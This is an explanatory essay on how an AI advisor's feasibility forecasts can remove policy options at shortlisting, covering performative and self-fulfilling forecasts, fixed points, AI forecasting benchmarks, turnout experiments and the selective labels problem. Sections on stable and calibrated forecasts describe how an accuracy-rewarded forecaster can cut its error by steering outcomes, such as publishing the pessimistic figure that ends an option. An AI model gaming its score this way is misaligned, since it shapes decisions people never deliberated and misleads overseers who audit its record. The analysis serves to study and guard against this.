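# How an AI advisor's feasibility forecasts can remove options before anyone deliberates

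## What a feasibility forecast is and where it enters a decision

A feasibility forecast is an estimate of how likely an option is to be achieved, given as a probability ("10%") or a label ("unrealistic"), for example. Officials and managers have always made such estimates, mostly in their heads, and some now ask AI systems for help. A forecast differs from a recommendation because it leaves open whether the option is a good idea. It can still determine what happens, because people seldom spend time on things they expect to fail.

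Suppose a city council wants less traffic in its centre, and an officer asks an AI advisor for options and the prospects of each. The advisor lists bus lanes, more expensive parking, a school-run scheme and a congestion charge (a fee for driving into the centre at busy hours), and it gives the charge a 10% chance of passing. The transport committee's agenda has room for three items, so the officer picks the other three. The committee never debates the charge or votes on it. A year later the city has no congestion charge, as the forecast would have led anyone to expect. It is still hard to say whether 10% was a good estimate, because the charge might have passed if the committee had considered it.

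### The stages of a decision

Most decisions go through five stages: someone thinks of options, someone shortlists them, a group deliberates, the group chooses, and other people carry out the choice. People often loop back to earlier stages. A forecast can have a different effect at each stage.

While people are still thinking of options, an advisor's forecast may never appear in writing. An officer who asks for "realistic" ways to cut traffic invites the advisor to drop the unlikely ones before it answers. Forecasting is also poorly suited to this stage. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* argues that forecasting tests possibilities somebody has already proposed, and that it is a mistake to expect it to produce new ones. Forecasts are also likely to be biased against novelty. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Definitions, digital and distance* says that many AI systems "embed the past"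 through existing data, assumptions and power relationships. An advisor that judges prospects by precedent will tend to give lower odds to options without one, and a city that has never charged drivers has no local precedent for doing so.

The forecast probably has its largest effect, with the least effort, at shortlisting. One person often draws up the shortlist quickly and without minutes, and a low number is a convenient cut-off. The officer could have read 10% as a sign that the option needed work, and called the two or three councillors whose support was in doubt. But with only three slots on the agenda, it was more natural to read it as a reason to drop the option.

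Once an option reaches deliberation, the forecast is one consideration among several, and a councillor can ask where it came from, though a bare number gives her little to work with. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that decision-makers also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less so. Had the advisor written "10%, mainly because shopkeepers oppose it and nobody has offered them anything", the committee could have considered making the shopkeepers an offer.

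The forecast matters again at the vote. A councillor who favours the charge but expects it to lose may back dearer parking instead, to avoid a public defeat. If enough of her colleagues reason the same way, the charge loses even though a majority privately favours it. If the council does adopt the charge, a forecast that it is "unlikely to be running by 2028" can still delay it, because managers hold back their best staff and contractors ask for more money to cover the risk.

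So an option can go missing in more than one way, and the difference matters to anyone who has to look for it afterwards:

- The advisor never mentions it. The transcript then holds no trace of the congestion charge, and an auditor will notice the gap only by drawing up a separate list of options.
- The advisor mentions it and labels it unrealistic, as in the council's case. The label stays in the record, where somebody can question it.
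- It stays on the list but nobody prepares it. The charge goes to committee as a fourth item with no costing, no map of the zone and no councillor ready to speak for it, next to three items that have all of these. It loses, and the minutes record an ordinary vote.

### Terms

The council's case gives an example of each term that the rest of the subject needs. The figures are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
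|---|---|---|
| Feasibility forecast | An estimate of how likely an option is to be achieved, as a probability or a label | "Congestion charge: 10% chance of passing" |
| Option set | Everything the decider could choose, whether or not anyone has thought of it | It includes a car-free weekday that nobody has proposed |
| Shortlist | The options that reach the discussion in which the decider chooses | Bus lanes, dearer parking, the school-run scheme |
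| Performative forecast | A forecast whose publication changes the chance of what it predicts | The charge's prospects shift once the officer has read "10%" |
| Self-fulfilling forecast | A performative forecast that moves the outcome towards what it predicts | Because of the 10%, nobody costs the charge, and it fails for want of a costing |
| Self-defeating forecast | A performative forecast that moves the outcome away from what it predicts | The 10% alarms clean-air campaigners, who lobby until the charge passes |
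| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies | Of all the measures the advisor puts at 30%, three in ten pass |
| Quadratic score, or Brier score | The squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0); lower is better | At 10%, the advisor scores 0.01 if the charge fails and 0.81 if it passes |
| Conditional forecast | The chance of an outcome in those cases where an option is chosen, whatever led to the choice | Traffic falls in 70% of cities that adopt a charge, many of which had good buses already |
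| Causal forecast | The chance of an outcome if the option were chosen for reasons unrelated to its prospects | Traffic would fall in 50% of cities if a lottery decided which of them adopted a charge |
| Counterfactual forecast | An estimate of what would happen if nobody read the forecast | The charge would have had a 25% chance if the officer had never seen the advisor's figure |

"Counterfactual" is the term most likely to cause confusion, because other writers use it for what the table calls a causal forecast. For example, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, asks how defunding the police would affect crime "compared to the counterfactual" in which funding stays constant. Alexander is comparing two policies, whereas the table's counterfactual forecast compares a world in which people read the forecast with one in which they do not. The usage of "self-defeating" is more settled.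 *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* applies it to warnings about AI and climate change, which may prompt the action that averts the danger.

How strongly a published figure moves the true chance differs from case to case, and a rule called the response function describes it.

### How good AI forecasters are in late 2026

On ordinary questions, the best AI systems now have roughly as good a record as the best human forecasters. An officer will therefore find it harder to dismiss a 10% forecast from one of these systems than from a colleague who is usually wrong.

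Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasts about events that have not happened yet, which Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe in *How well can large language models predict the future?* Each round has 500 yes/no questions, half from data series such as inflation figures and half from prediction platforms where people bet or vote on events. In October 2025 the best language model had a quadratic score of 0.101, adjusted for question difficulty, where lower is better. Superforecasters, the unusually accurate people identified by the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, scored 0.081. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25. If the trend at the time continued, the models would match superforecasters in November 2026.

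They did so sooner. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, by July 2026 the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the autumn scores on the index ForecastBench now uses, where 100 is perfect and 50 is the score for giving every event a 50% chance: 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little over 61 for language models without special tuning. Even the best scores are far from perfect. A forecaster would also get 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and a 31.1% chance to every event that did not.

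The gap between specialised and untuned systems matters to a council because an officer who types a question into an ordinary chat assistant may get something closer to the 61. A specialised forecaster is usually a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that takes it through a long research process, as Alexander explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). The gap may not last, since Alexander estimates that the general models are only about six months behind.

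There are good reasons to treat the ForecastBench comparison with care. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, on different questions from those the AI systems now answer, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally forecast and update in teams. Good Judgment has an interest because it sells superforecasting, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, also warns that its own extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. *The Copier Line* (2026), an analysis by the pseudonymous Dominus, describes another weakness. On questions from prediction platforms, the institute shows many entrants the current market price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that price, and none demonstrably beat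 it after correction for the number of tests. Dominus also found that the superforecasters' published market score had fallen 4.7 points in four months although their forecasts had not changed, so only scores from the same date are comparable.

FutureEval, a tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, avoids relying on old human forecasts by having people and bots compete each season. Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so the choice of bots also mattered a good deal.

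This is better evidence of near-equality than ForecastBench offers, but it covers short-range questions. In the spring round, Metaculus scored the bots on 297 questions that resolved between January and May. The council's question also differs because the people who read a forecast about the congestion charge decide its fate, so the forecast could change the outcome. A forecast is unlikely to affect whether Messi scores more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which is one of the ForecastBench examples that Good Judgment quotes. Skill on ordinary questions also does not guarantee equal skill on conditional ones, where Alexander reports that AI systems still lag behind the top humans.

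### AI in policy advice

Governments have begun to use AI at the stages where officials add or drop options. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Kanders, 2026) describes Policy Atlas, a tool from the British innovation charity Nesta that finds and summarises policy evidence. Forty people at the UK's Department of Health and Social Care and ten at the Cabinet Office have taken part in pilots on live policy questions. Users most valued quick orientation and comparison with other countries. A Treasury economist thought it could help draw up "a long list of potential options". This use widens the range of options, and Kanders found that departmental teams often start from a narrow set of familiar ones.

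The same research also found a conflicting demand. Teams at the centre of government may have to decide whether an idea is plausible before they commission any detailed work on it, and a former adviser to the prime minister wanted to see the balance of evidence at that point. An AI system that judged the idea's plausibility would be making a feasibility forecast at the shortlisting stage. This account comes from the tool's developer and reports what the adviser wanted, not a measured effect, though one health official said the tool saved a great deal of time in finding evidence and none in weighing it.

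Options can also disappear when someone condenses a list. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (2026) describes an automated pipeline in which a language model read 63 United Nations documents and returned 57 overlapping themes. The researchers merged these into nine, using criteria they wrote, and observe that whoever writes the criteria "decides which themes exist". The same would hold for an advisor that reduces forty traffic measures to six.

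Using AI only for the starting point gives little protection against narrowing the options, because an option is easiest to lose in the opening draft. This limit is still a common reassurance. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025), on a small pilot of AI-drafted policy, calls the drafts suited only to opening a discussion that humans then lead, which is a sensible judgment about their quality.

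### When narrowing does no harm

A committee with one evening cannot debate forty measures, so somebody has to narrow the choice. Time spent on a hopeless measure is taken from the rest, and some bad ideas get through for want of an early warning. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, gives the example of Transforming Rehabilitation, a £3.7 billion reform of the probation service in England and Wales that the Ministry of Justice launched in 2014 without a pilot. It paid private companies by results, although data on reoffending takes two years to arrive and nobody can attribute it to a single provider. Gilbert calls the failure predictable. Ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million. A forecast that stopped the scheme at the shortlist would have been worth a great deal, but it would have had to be a forecast of whether the scheme could work. An accurate forecast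 of whether it could be adopted would not have stopped it, since the ministry did adopt it.

Forecasts also do not always sway people, so the officer might have ignored the 10% forecast. In *Powerless Predictions*, Leicht finds that even landmark predictions about AI have done remarkably little to change the policy work of people close to the forecasters.

Narrowing is harmful, then, only under certain conditions. The forecast may be wrong, so that the officer drops a charge that had an even chance. Or the forecast may make itself accurate, so that the charge has a 10% chance once the figure circulates but would have had 25% without it.

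In the remaining case, the councillors never learn that anything was dropped, and even a sound forecast can leave them worse off. Suppose the charge would cut traffic by 20% and has its 10% chance of passing, while bus lanes would cut traffic by 3% and have a 60% chance. On average, trying for the charge would cut traffic by 2% and trying for the bus lanes by 1.8%. A committee that knew this might well try for the charge.

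## Working out whether a forecast will change its own outcome

The 10% forecast for the congestion charge may have proved correct only because the officer read it. Economists have argued since the 1920s about whether a public forecast can influence events and still be right. It can, and sometimes several different forecasts would each prove correct if given, so two honest advisors could give the same council very different figures.

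### Why a correct public forecast usually exists

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction*, he reasoned that a forecast with enough authority and reach causes economic activity that changes the outcome, so the forecast no longer fits. He thought this problem affected predictions about society in general, but not about nature.

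Some forecasts prevent the outcome they predict. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case in his essay "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy". *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a modern example. A bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the extra cost pushes the applicant into the default that the model predicted.

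In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern mathematically. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices and distinguished a private forecast, which nobody acts on, from a public one, which can change events. Simon studied elections, where a forecast may draw voters to the likely winner or the likely loser. All three concluded that a correct public forecast exists as long as people's reactions are continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the published figure never makes the outcome jump.

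The proof needs only the response function g(p), the true chance of the event after a forecast of p is made public. On a graph of g(p) against p, the diagonal marks where the two are equal. Because a chance can't be below 0 or above 1, the curve starts on or above the diagonal at p = 0 and ends on or below it at p = 1. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point g(p) = p. This value of p is called a fixed point, a forecast that matches the true chance after people have reacted to it.

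Morgenstern was wrong to think that a forecast can't be accurate if it influences the outcome. But several different forecasts may each come true if announced, and the proof doesn't show that any of them would lead to a good outcome for the people concerned.

### The council's three fixed points

Suppose the response function for the congestion charge is:

- g(p) = 0.1 when p is below 0.3
- g(p) = 0.1 + 3(p − 0.3) when p is from 0.3 to 0.5
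- g(p) = 0.7 when p is above 0.5

If the forecast is below 30%, the officer leaves the charge off the agenda, and it passes only if a councillor revives it another way. If the forecast is above 50%, the officer gives the charge a slot, orders a costing and finds a councillor to speak for it. Between 30% and 50%, the officer does more work on the charge as the forecast rises, and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises its true chance of passing by three points.

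| Published forecast | What the officer does | True chance after publication |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Leaves the charge off the agenda | 10% |
| 25% | Leaves the charge off the agenda | 10% |
| 35% | Does a little preparation | 25% |
| 40% | Does some preparation | 40% |
| 45% | Does most of the preparation | 55% |
| 70% | Prepares it fully | 70% |
| 90% | Prepares it fully | 70% |

The fixed points are the values of p where g(p) = p. The low range gives p = 0.1 and the high range gives p = 0.7. In the middle range, p = 0.1 + 3(p − 0.3) simplifies to 2p = 0.8, so p = 0.4.

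A forecast of 40% is correct but unstable, because updating magnifies any small error. If the advisor publishes 41%, the true chance is 43%. Updating the forecast to 43% raises the true chance to 49%, and further updates lead to 67% and then 70%. A forecast that starts at 39% falls to 37%, 31%, 13% and then 10%. Each update triples the distance from 40% until the forecast leaves the middle range. Around 10% and 70% the curve is flat, so small errors disappear. For example, a forecast of 12% still produces a true chance of 10%, and the next update corrects the forecast.

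Suppose a hundred councils all react in this way. If one advisor tells each council that its congestion charge has a 10% chance of passing, ten charges pass, whereas seventy pass if another advisor puts the chance at 70%. Both advisors are honest and perfectly calibrated, so an auditor who looks only at calibration would give them the same mark, even though sixty more cities have a congestion charge under the second advisor.

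Asking for the charge's "real" chance doesn't help. If the officer had never seen a figure, the chance would have been 25%. That is a good private forecast in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense, but once the advisor publishes it, the officer drops the charge and the true chance falls to 10%.

There can be several fixed points only if the true chance responds strongly to the forecast. Between one fixed point and the next, g(p) must rise by as much as p, so somewhere in that range a one-point rise in the forecast must raise the true chance by at least one point. With a weaker response, such as g(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p, a pessimistic forecast still lowers the charge's chance, but the only correct forecast is 20%. Strong responses are most likely where people use cut-offs. For example, if an agenda has room for three options, a slightly higher forecast can move an option from fourth place to third and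 so onto the agenda.

A self-defeating forecast gives the advisor less choice about which figure to publish. Suppose clean-air campaigners follow the forecasts, working hard when the charge looks doomed and relaxing when it looks safe, so that g(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p. A forecast of 10% then produces an 82% chance, and a forecast of 90% produces an 18% chance. The only fixed point, where the forecast equals the chance it produces, is 50%. An advisor that starts at 10% and keeps updating would publish 82%, 24%, 70% and 34%, with each figure a fifth closer to 50% than the last. The forecasts would look erratic for a while, but they could settle only at 50%, which would not end the option.

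### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt brought the problem into machine learning, where a model makes forecasts for many cases and engineers keep retraining it on new data. They defined two targets. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower error on the data that arises after its release. It is performatively optimal if its error on the data it causes is no higher than any other model's error on the data that model would cause.

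For one probability and the quadratic score, a stable forecast is a fixed point, meaning that the outcome occurs at the published rate. If the advisor publishes 10% and a tenth of the charges pass, no other figure would have scored better on those results. The word "stable" can mislead, because 40% also qualifies, although later forecasts move away from it after even the smallest error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data people see never contradict what they already believe.

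Anyone can check stability with the data at hand, but optimality is much harder to establish. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, the checker has to know how every other model would have done on the data that using that model would have produced. For example, a council that received a forecast of 10% has no record of what would have happened after a forecast of 70%.

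The 2020 paper also shows that, for a well-behaved measure of error, repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to each change in the model. For one probability and a squared error, this means that a one-point change in the forecast must always move the true chance by less than a point. The campaigners' case meets this condition because the chance moves by 0.8 points. The council's case fails it because the chance moves by three points in the middle range. Retraining there ends at 10% or 70% depending on the advisor's first forecast, and an advisor has little reason to start high in a city that has never charged drivers.

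"Optimal" refers only to the forecast's error, not to traffic or clean air. In the council's case, the performatively optimal forecast is the 10% that ends the charge. This matters once the advisor is rewarded for accuracy, because the reward then favors that forecast.

### Calibrated and uninformative

The 1954 proof shows that a correct forecast exists but not how to find it, and it does not cover reactions that change abruptly as the forecast changes. Such reactions are common. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) gives the example of school counsellors, who often give extra attention to pupils whose predicted chances fall below a fixed threshold. He proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, whatever rule people's reactions follow.

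The method needs a long series of forecasts. Before each one, the forecaster adds up its past errors separately for every figure it might publish, giving more weight to past cases with similar circumstances and a similar published figure. If outcomes in those cases were above the forecasts, it should go higher, and if they were below, lower. It publishes the figure at which the weighted errors cancel out, or 0 or 1 if they never do. After n rounds it has n forecasting rules, and it picks one at random for each new case. The remaining miscalibration shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many rounds would halve it.

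Perdomo shows that the method can work within groups as well as overall, for instance for small towns and large cities separately. It takes about as much data and computing as the same task would if forecasts had no influence. A council that votes once on a charge could not use the method, but a supplier whose advisor serves hundreds of councils might be able to. The supplier could then report excellent calibration without knowing how much the forecasts had shaped the results.

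Perdomo then gives an example in which calibration is useless. Let g(p) = p + 0.01 when p is 0.5 or less, and g(p) = p − 0.01 when p is above 0.5. Every forecast is wrong by exactly one percentage point, so this function has no fixed point, and its curve jumps over the diagonal at 0.5. The forecaster can still become calibrated by tossing a coin to choose between 0.5 and a very slightly higher figure. The event happens 51% of the time after the lower forecast and about 49% of the time after the higher one. Anyone who groups these two forecasts together will find that the event happens half the time, which matches a forecast of about a half. As the two figures get closer together, the discrepancy becomes too small to detect with any check that varies smoothly with the forecast.

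These forecasts are always about 50%, so they don't help predict which events will happen. Their average squared error is 0.25, the same as for a forecaster who says 50% to everything. If the forecaster always published 0, the event would happen 1% of the time, and the average squared error would be 0.01. Always publishing 1 would also give an error of 0.01.

The reason is that the expected squared error has two parts:

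g(p) × (1 − g(p)) + (g(p) − p)²

A forecast's expected squared error depends on how unpredictable the event is and how far the forecast is from the true chance. In Perdomo's example, the forecast is always off by one percentage point, which adds only 0.0001 to the error. Almost all of the error comes from unpredictability, which is greatest when the true chance is a half, so the calibrated forecaster ends up with the largest expected error in the range.

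Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce error in such a setting. A forecaster can learn, by fitting the existing data better, or steer, by changing the data into something easier to predict. The drop in error from 0.25 to 0.01 comes entirely from steering. On the outcomes that followed the 50% forecasts, a forecast of 0 would have had an error of about 0.5, twice that of the 50% forecasts. It does well only because issuing it stops the event from happening. A forecast of 1 does equally well by making the event almost certain, so there is no reason based on error to prefer one over the other, even if the public badly wants the event.

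The example is extreme because the people in it make almost any published figure come true. Real reactions are weaker, and experiments give some idea of how much weaker.

### Election forecasts and turnout

Elections are a good setting for measuring how people react to forecasts, because researchers can randomly vary what voters see. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reports two studies of whether win probabilities discourage people from voting.

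In the survey study, 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center panel read about an imaginary Senate race in which one candidate shared their views. Some saw the candidate's expected share of the vote, some saw the chance of winning, and some saw both. A lead looks far larger as a probability, and in these made-up polls 55% of the vote corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. People who saw the 55% expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while people who saw the 87% expected 64.6%. Those who saw probabilities were also more certain about who would win.

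The other study was a game with money at stake. Each of 1,171 people received $15 and played five rounds, each time on a randomly chosen team. Voting for the team cost $1, and players gained $2 if their team won or lost $2 if it didn't. Before players decided whether to vote, the researchers showed them a randomly drawn projected vote share and win probability. When the win probability was 20 points away from 50%, voting fell by 3.4% (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1). At 40 points away, it fell by 6.9% (3.6 to 10.2). The projected vote share had no detectable effect.

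A forecast that lowers turnout can change who wins only if it keeps more of one side's supporters at home. It is self-defeating if those are the favourite's supporters and self-fulfilling if they are the underdog's. In the game, players whose team was ahead and players whose team was behind reacted about equally, which would tend to leave the result unchanged. Westwood and colleagues suggest that the 2016 presidential election may have been different, because the audience for forecasts leaned left, so Hillary Clinton's supporters probably saw more of them.

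Their conclusions were disputed. The forecaster Nate Silver said that the paper should not have been published, because its experiment showed people to be underconfident. Gelman (2020), in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, could not see where Silver got this from. One result is consistent with Silver's claim, though. People who saw an 87% chance of victory estimated the chance at only 69.9% on average. The political scientist Matt Grossman offered a way to reconcile the two sides. People may lower the probability they are shown but still imagine a landslide, and imagining a landslide may be what keeps them from voting.

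Oleg Urminsky's objection is harder to answer. He and Lucy Shen also found that seeing probabilities makes people overestimate a lead. In one of their studies, people who saw Clinton's chance of winning guessed that she would get 60.5% of the vote, when the forecast was 52.6%. But Urminsky and Shen found no significant effect on whether people said they would vote, even after pooling four studies with 854 participants (p = 0.13), and neither did the survey by Westwood and colleagues. A member of Westwood's team replied that 93% of their respondents said they would vote, which left little room for an effect to show, and that the effect appeared once voting cost money. Urminsky also pointed out that probabilities distort people's impressions least in close races, where a few missing votes matter most.

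Gelman thought the evidence on impressions was sound. He said he did not know whether forecasts affect turnout, partly because Urminsky and Shen's null result was too imprecise to settle the question.

Trials in real elections have also produced conflicting results. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) gave voters polls that showed either a close race or a clear lead. The polls changed voters' beliefs but not turnout, and a much larger trial during the 2014 elections for state governors also found little relationship between perceived closeness and turnout. The researchers caution that the strength of this evidence depends on assumptions about how much the polls changed beliefs. Biggers, Hendry and Huber did find an increase in turnout, which they report in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*. How voters received the message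 may explain part of the difference. According to Westwood and colleagues, earlier trials found an effect among people who heard about a close race by telephone but none among those sent postcards, which many recipients may never have read.

The largest cited estimate comes from French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls came out. It is a poor guide to the effect of ordinary forecasts, since an exit poll nearly reveals the result.

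Overall, the evidence is consistent with a small effect on turnout or with none. Even a small effect could matter in a close race. By Gelman's arithmetic, a candidate who polls at 52%, with a standard error of two points, has an 84% chance of winning. By the same calculation, one extra point of the vote would raise a candidate's chance from 50% to 69%. A weak effect on each voter can therefore make the result respond steeply to the forecast, provided the effect falls mainly on one side. In a committee of eleven, influencing one councillor can be enough to change the result.

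### Voters who expect other voters to object

Turnout experiments study people who don't vote because the result looks settled. The councillor who prefers the congestion charge still votes, but she backs higher parking fees because she expects the charge to lose. Corbett, Voelkel and colleagues (2022) studied this behaviour in *Pragmatic bias impedes women's access to political leadership*, among Democrats choosing a candidate to run against Donald Trump in 2020. Their six studies had 7,895 participants.

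In a survey of 984 likely primary voters, 76% thought that a woman would find it harder than a man to beat Trump. They also said which candidate they would choose as president if victory were guaranteed, and which they would actually vote for. People whose favourite was a woman were 13 percentage points more likely to switch to a candidate of the other sex than people whose favourite was a man. Among people who preferred a woman, those who doubted that women could win were more likely to switch.

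These voters were too pessimistic about other people. In the wider sample of registered voters, 52.5% said they were very or extremely ready for a woman president, but only 15.7% thought most Americans were. Women who run for Congress also win general elections as often as men do. Corbett and colleagues note that this doesn't prove equal treatment, since the women who get that far may be better qualified than the men.

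The researchers then tried to correct the pessimism. In an experiment with another 1,385 Democrats, they told some that 52.5% of voters were ready for a woman. These people came to believe that more Americans were ready, but they were no more inclined to vote for a woman themselves. In three later experiments, with 1,475, 459 and 3,002 people, the researchers presented evidence that women receive as much support as men in general elections, which raised intentions to vote for a woman by about 3%. Voelkel told Stanford News (2022) that describing what others do may be more persuasive than describing what they think. If councillors respond the same way, a report that comparable cities have adopted a charge would improve its prospects more than a favourable poll would.

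Corbett and colleagues acknowledge that the 3% effect, which comes from ratings of several candidates, is small. When people had to pick just one candidate, the effect was 6.1 and 9.9 percentage points in the two experiments with paid online workers. In the largest experiment, which had a nationally representative sample, it was 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers suggest that this sample may have paid less attention, or that the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect on a single choice. About a month after the earliest of the three experiments, one of the two measures still showed an effect. All of the experiments measured voting intentions, not actual votes.

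Another result from the same paper may matter more to someone designing an advisor. In a study of 590 people, the researchers varied the order of the questions. People who had just judged whether Elizabeth Warren or Joe Biden was more likely to beat Trump were less inclined to vote for Warren than people who had just said which of the two they preferred. The difference was small (0.17 standard deviations), and smaller still when compared with people who got the voting question first. Nobody had shown them a forecast, so thinking about feasibility just before the choice seems to have been enough to lower support for Warren.

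Japanese respondents, like American Democrats, show a gap between what they want and what they expect. *The Preference-Expectation Gap in Support for Female Candidates* reports experiments in which people choosing between invented candidates favoured women by 3.5 to 5.4 percentage points. When asked who would win, respondents favoured men by 3.1 points. A party that selected candidates based on these expectations would pass over the women its voters preferred, and would see no results suggesting it had made a mistake.

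### Questions to ask about a particular forecast

Nobody will know the response function for a real congestion charge. A user can still usually tell whether a forecast is likely to change its outcome, and often in which direction, by asking who will read it, whether they can act on it, and whether success depends on other people joining in.

A forecast's effect on its own outcome can depend more on how much power its readers have than on how many there are. Westwood and colleagues recount that James Comey, the director of the FBI in 2016, later said that because he was certain Clinton would win, he had felt it his duty to tell Congress he was reopening the inquiry into her emails. For the congestion charge, the reader who matters is the officer who draws up the agenda. An AI advisor may also give similar figures to officers in many cities, so one pessimistic estimate could keep a measure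 off all of their agendas.

Those readers must also be able to affect the predicted outcome. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a hurricane forecast, which can save thousands of lives but does not alter the storm's path. The forecast must also reach readers while they can still act. On the night of the 2018 US elections, an error in FiveThirtyEight's live forecast briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Betting odds on a Republican win rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds rose by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. Traders could react within minutes, but most voters had already voted, so the forecast could move prices but have very little effect on the election. An agenda-setter can affect the outcome much more easily, because the forecast arrives before anyone has done any work and dropping the option takes no effort.

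Whether a forecast fulfils or defeats itself depends partly on whether people gain from others doing the same thing. A congestion charge needs votes, a costing and a sponsor, and each supporter's effort is worth more if others contribute too, so low expectations tend to fulfil themselves. A forecast tends to defeat itself when people do better by going where others do not. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a navigation app that directs everybody leaving a concert to the fastest road, which then fills up and is no longer the fastest.

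When a forecast's effect depends on a single reader, that reader's response to bad news determines whether the forecast defeats or fulfils itself. Fybish and Susnjak compare two kinds of hospital model. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, staff may arrange extra care that keeps the patient at home, and the forecast defeats itself. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the forecast fulfils itself. An officer who treats 10% as a reason to call the doubtful councillors is acting like the staff who arrange extra care, while one who treats it as a reason to cross the charge off is acting like the doctors who withdraw treatment.

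Fybish and Susnjak propose giving models already in use two separate ratings of low, medium or high, one for how strongly their forecasts change later data and one for how serious the consequences of that change are. They admit that the ratings are subjective. Where the consequences are serious, they advise against letting a model retrain automatically, even if its influence seems weak. This advice would suit the council's advisor too. If its supplier retrained it automatically on which measures had passed, its forecast for congestion charges could settle at 10%, and each new year of data would seem to confirm that figure.

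## Reading an accuracy record when rejected options are never tried

Suppose councils ask an AI advisor about 100 options, and it gives each a 10% chance of succeeding if tried. The advisor is too pessimistic, and 40 of them would succeed. Each trial costs £1 million and each success pays £5 million. By the advisor's estimate, the average trial would lose £0.5 million (0.1 × 5 − 1 = −0.5), so the councils drop all 100 options. At the true success rate, the average trial would gain £1 million (0.4 × 5 − 1 = 1), so the councils have given up a total gain of £100 million.

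The advisor's record still looks excellent. If an auditor records every option as "did not happen", each forecast gets a quadratic score of 0.01. The table compares this result with what would have happened if the councils had tried every option.

| Forecast for each option | What the councils do | Successes | Average quadratic score | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Try nothing | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
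| 10% | Try everything anyway | 40 | 0.33 | 100 |
| 40% | Try everything | 40 | 0.24 | 100 |

When the options it rejects are never tried, the pessimistic advisor scores better than an advisor with exactly the right figure by a factor of 24. Proper testing would show that its forecasts are less accurate than answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25.

Checking calibration would mislead the auditor further. With forecasts of 10% each, about ten of the 100 options should have happened, but none did. The auditor would conclude that the advisor had been too optimistic, and a supplier that retrained it on these results would push its forecasts towards zero.

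The advisor estimated whether an option would succeed if tried. When nobody tried it, the record can't show whether that estimate was accurate, so the auditor is wrong to score it and should leave the entry blank. For the council's congestion charge, the advisor instead forecast whether the charge would pass. The 10% forecast was accurate because it was a fixed point, meaning that the charge had a 10% chance of passing once the forecast was published.

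The blanks also mainly hide forecasts that are too pessimistic, while trials help correct many that are too optimistic. With these costs, a trial is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 20%. If the advisor gives 30% to options that really have a 10% chance, councils try them, most fail, and the failures can be used to correct its forecasts. If it gives 10% to options that really have a 40% chance, nobody tries them, so there are no results to correct it.

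Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail decisions, the example that Lakkaraju and colleagues used in 2017. A court can see whether a released defendant reoffends, but nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have done so. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) adds the problem to the theory of forecasts that change what they predict. It calls learning only from accepted cases a naive solution, because the model determines which cases are accepted.

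AI agents can have the same problem even when no human reads their forecasts. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes agents in which one component scores possible actions and blocks those below a cut-off. In the worst case, a mistakenly low score blocks an action, so the agent never sees the outcome that would correct the score. Making the agent's choices more random doesn't help if the randomness only affects actions above the cut-off. Somebody has to deliberately try some of the rejected actions to get the missing evidence.

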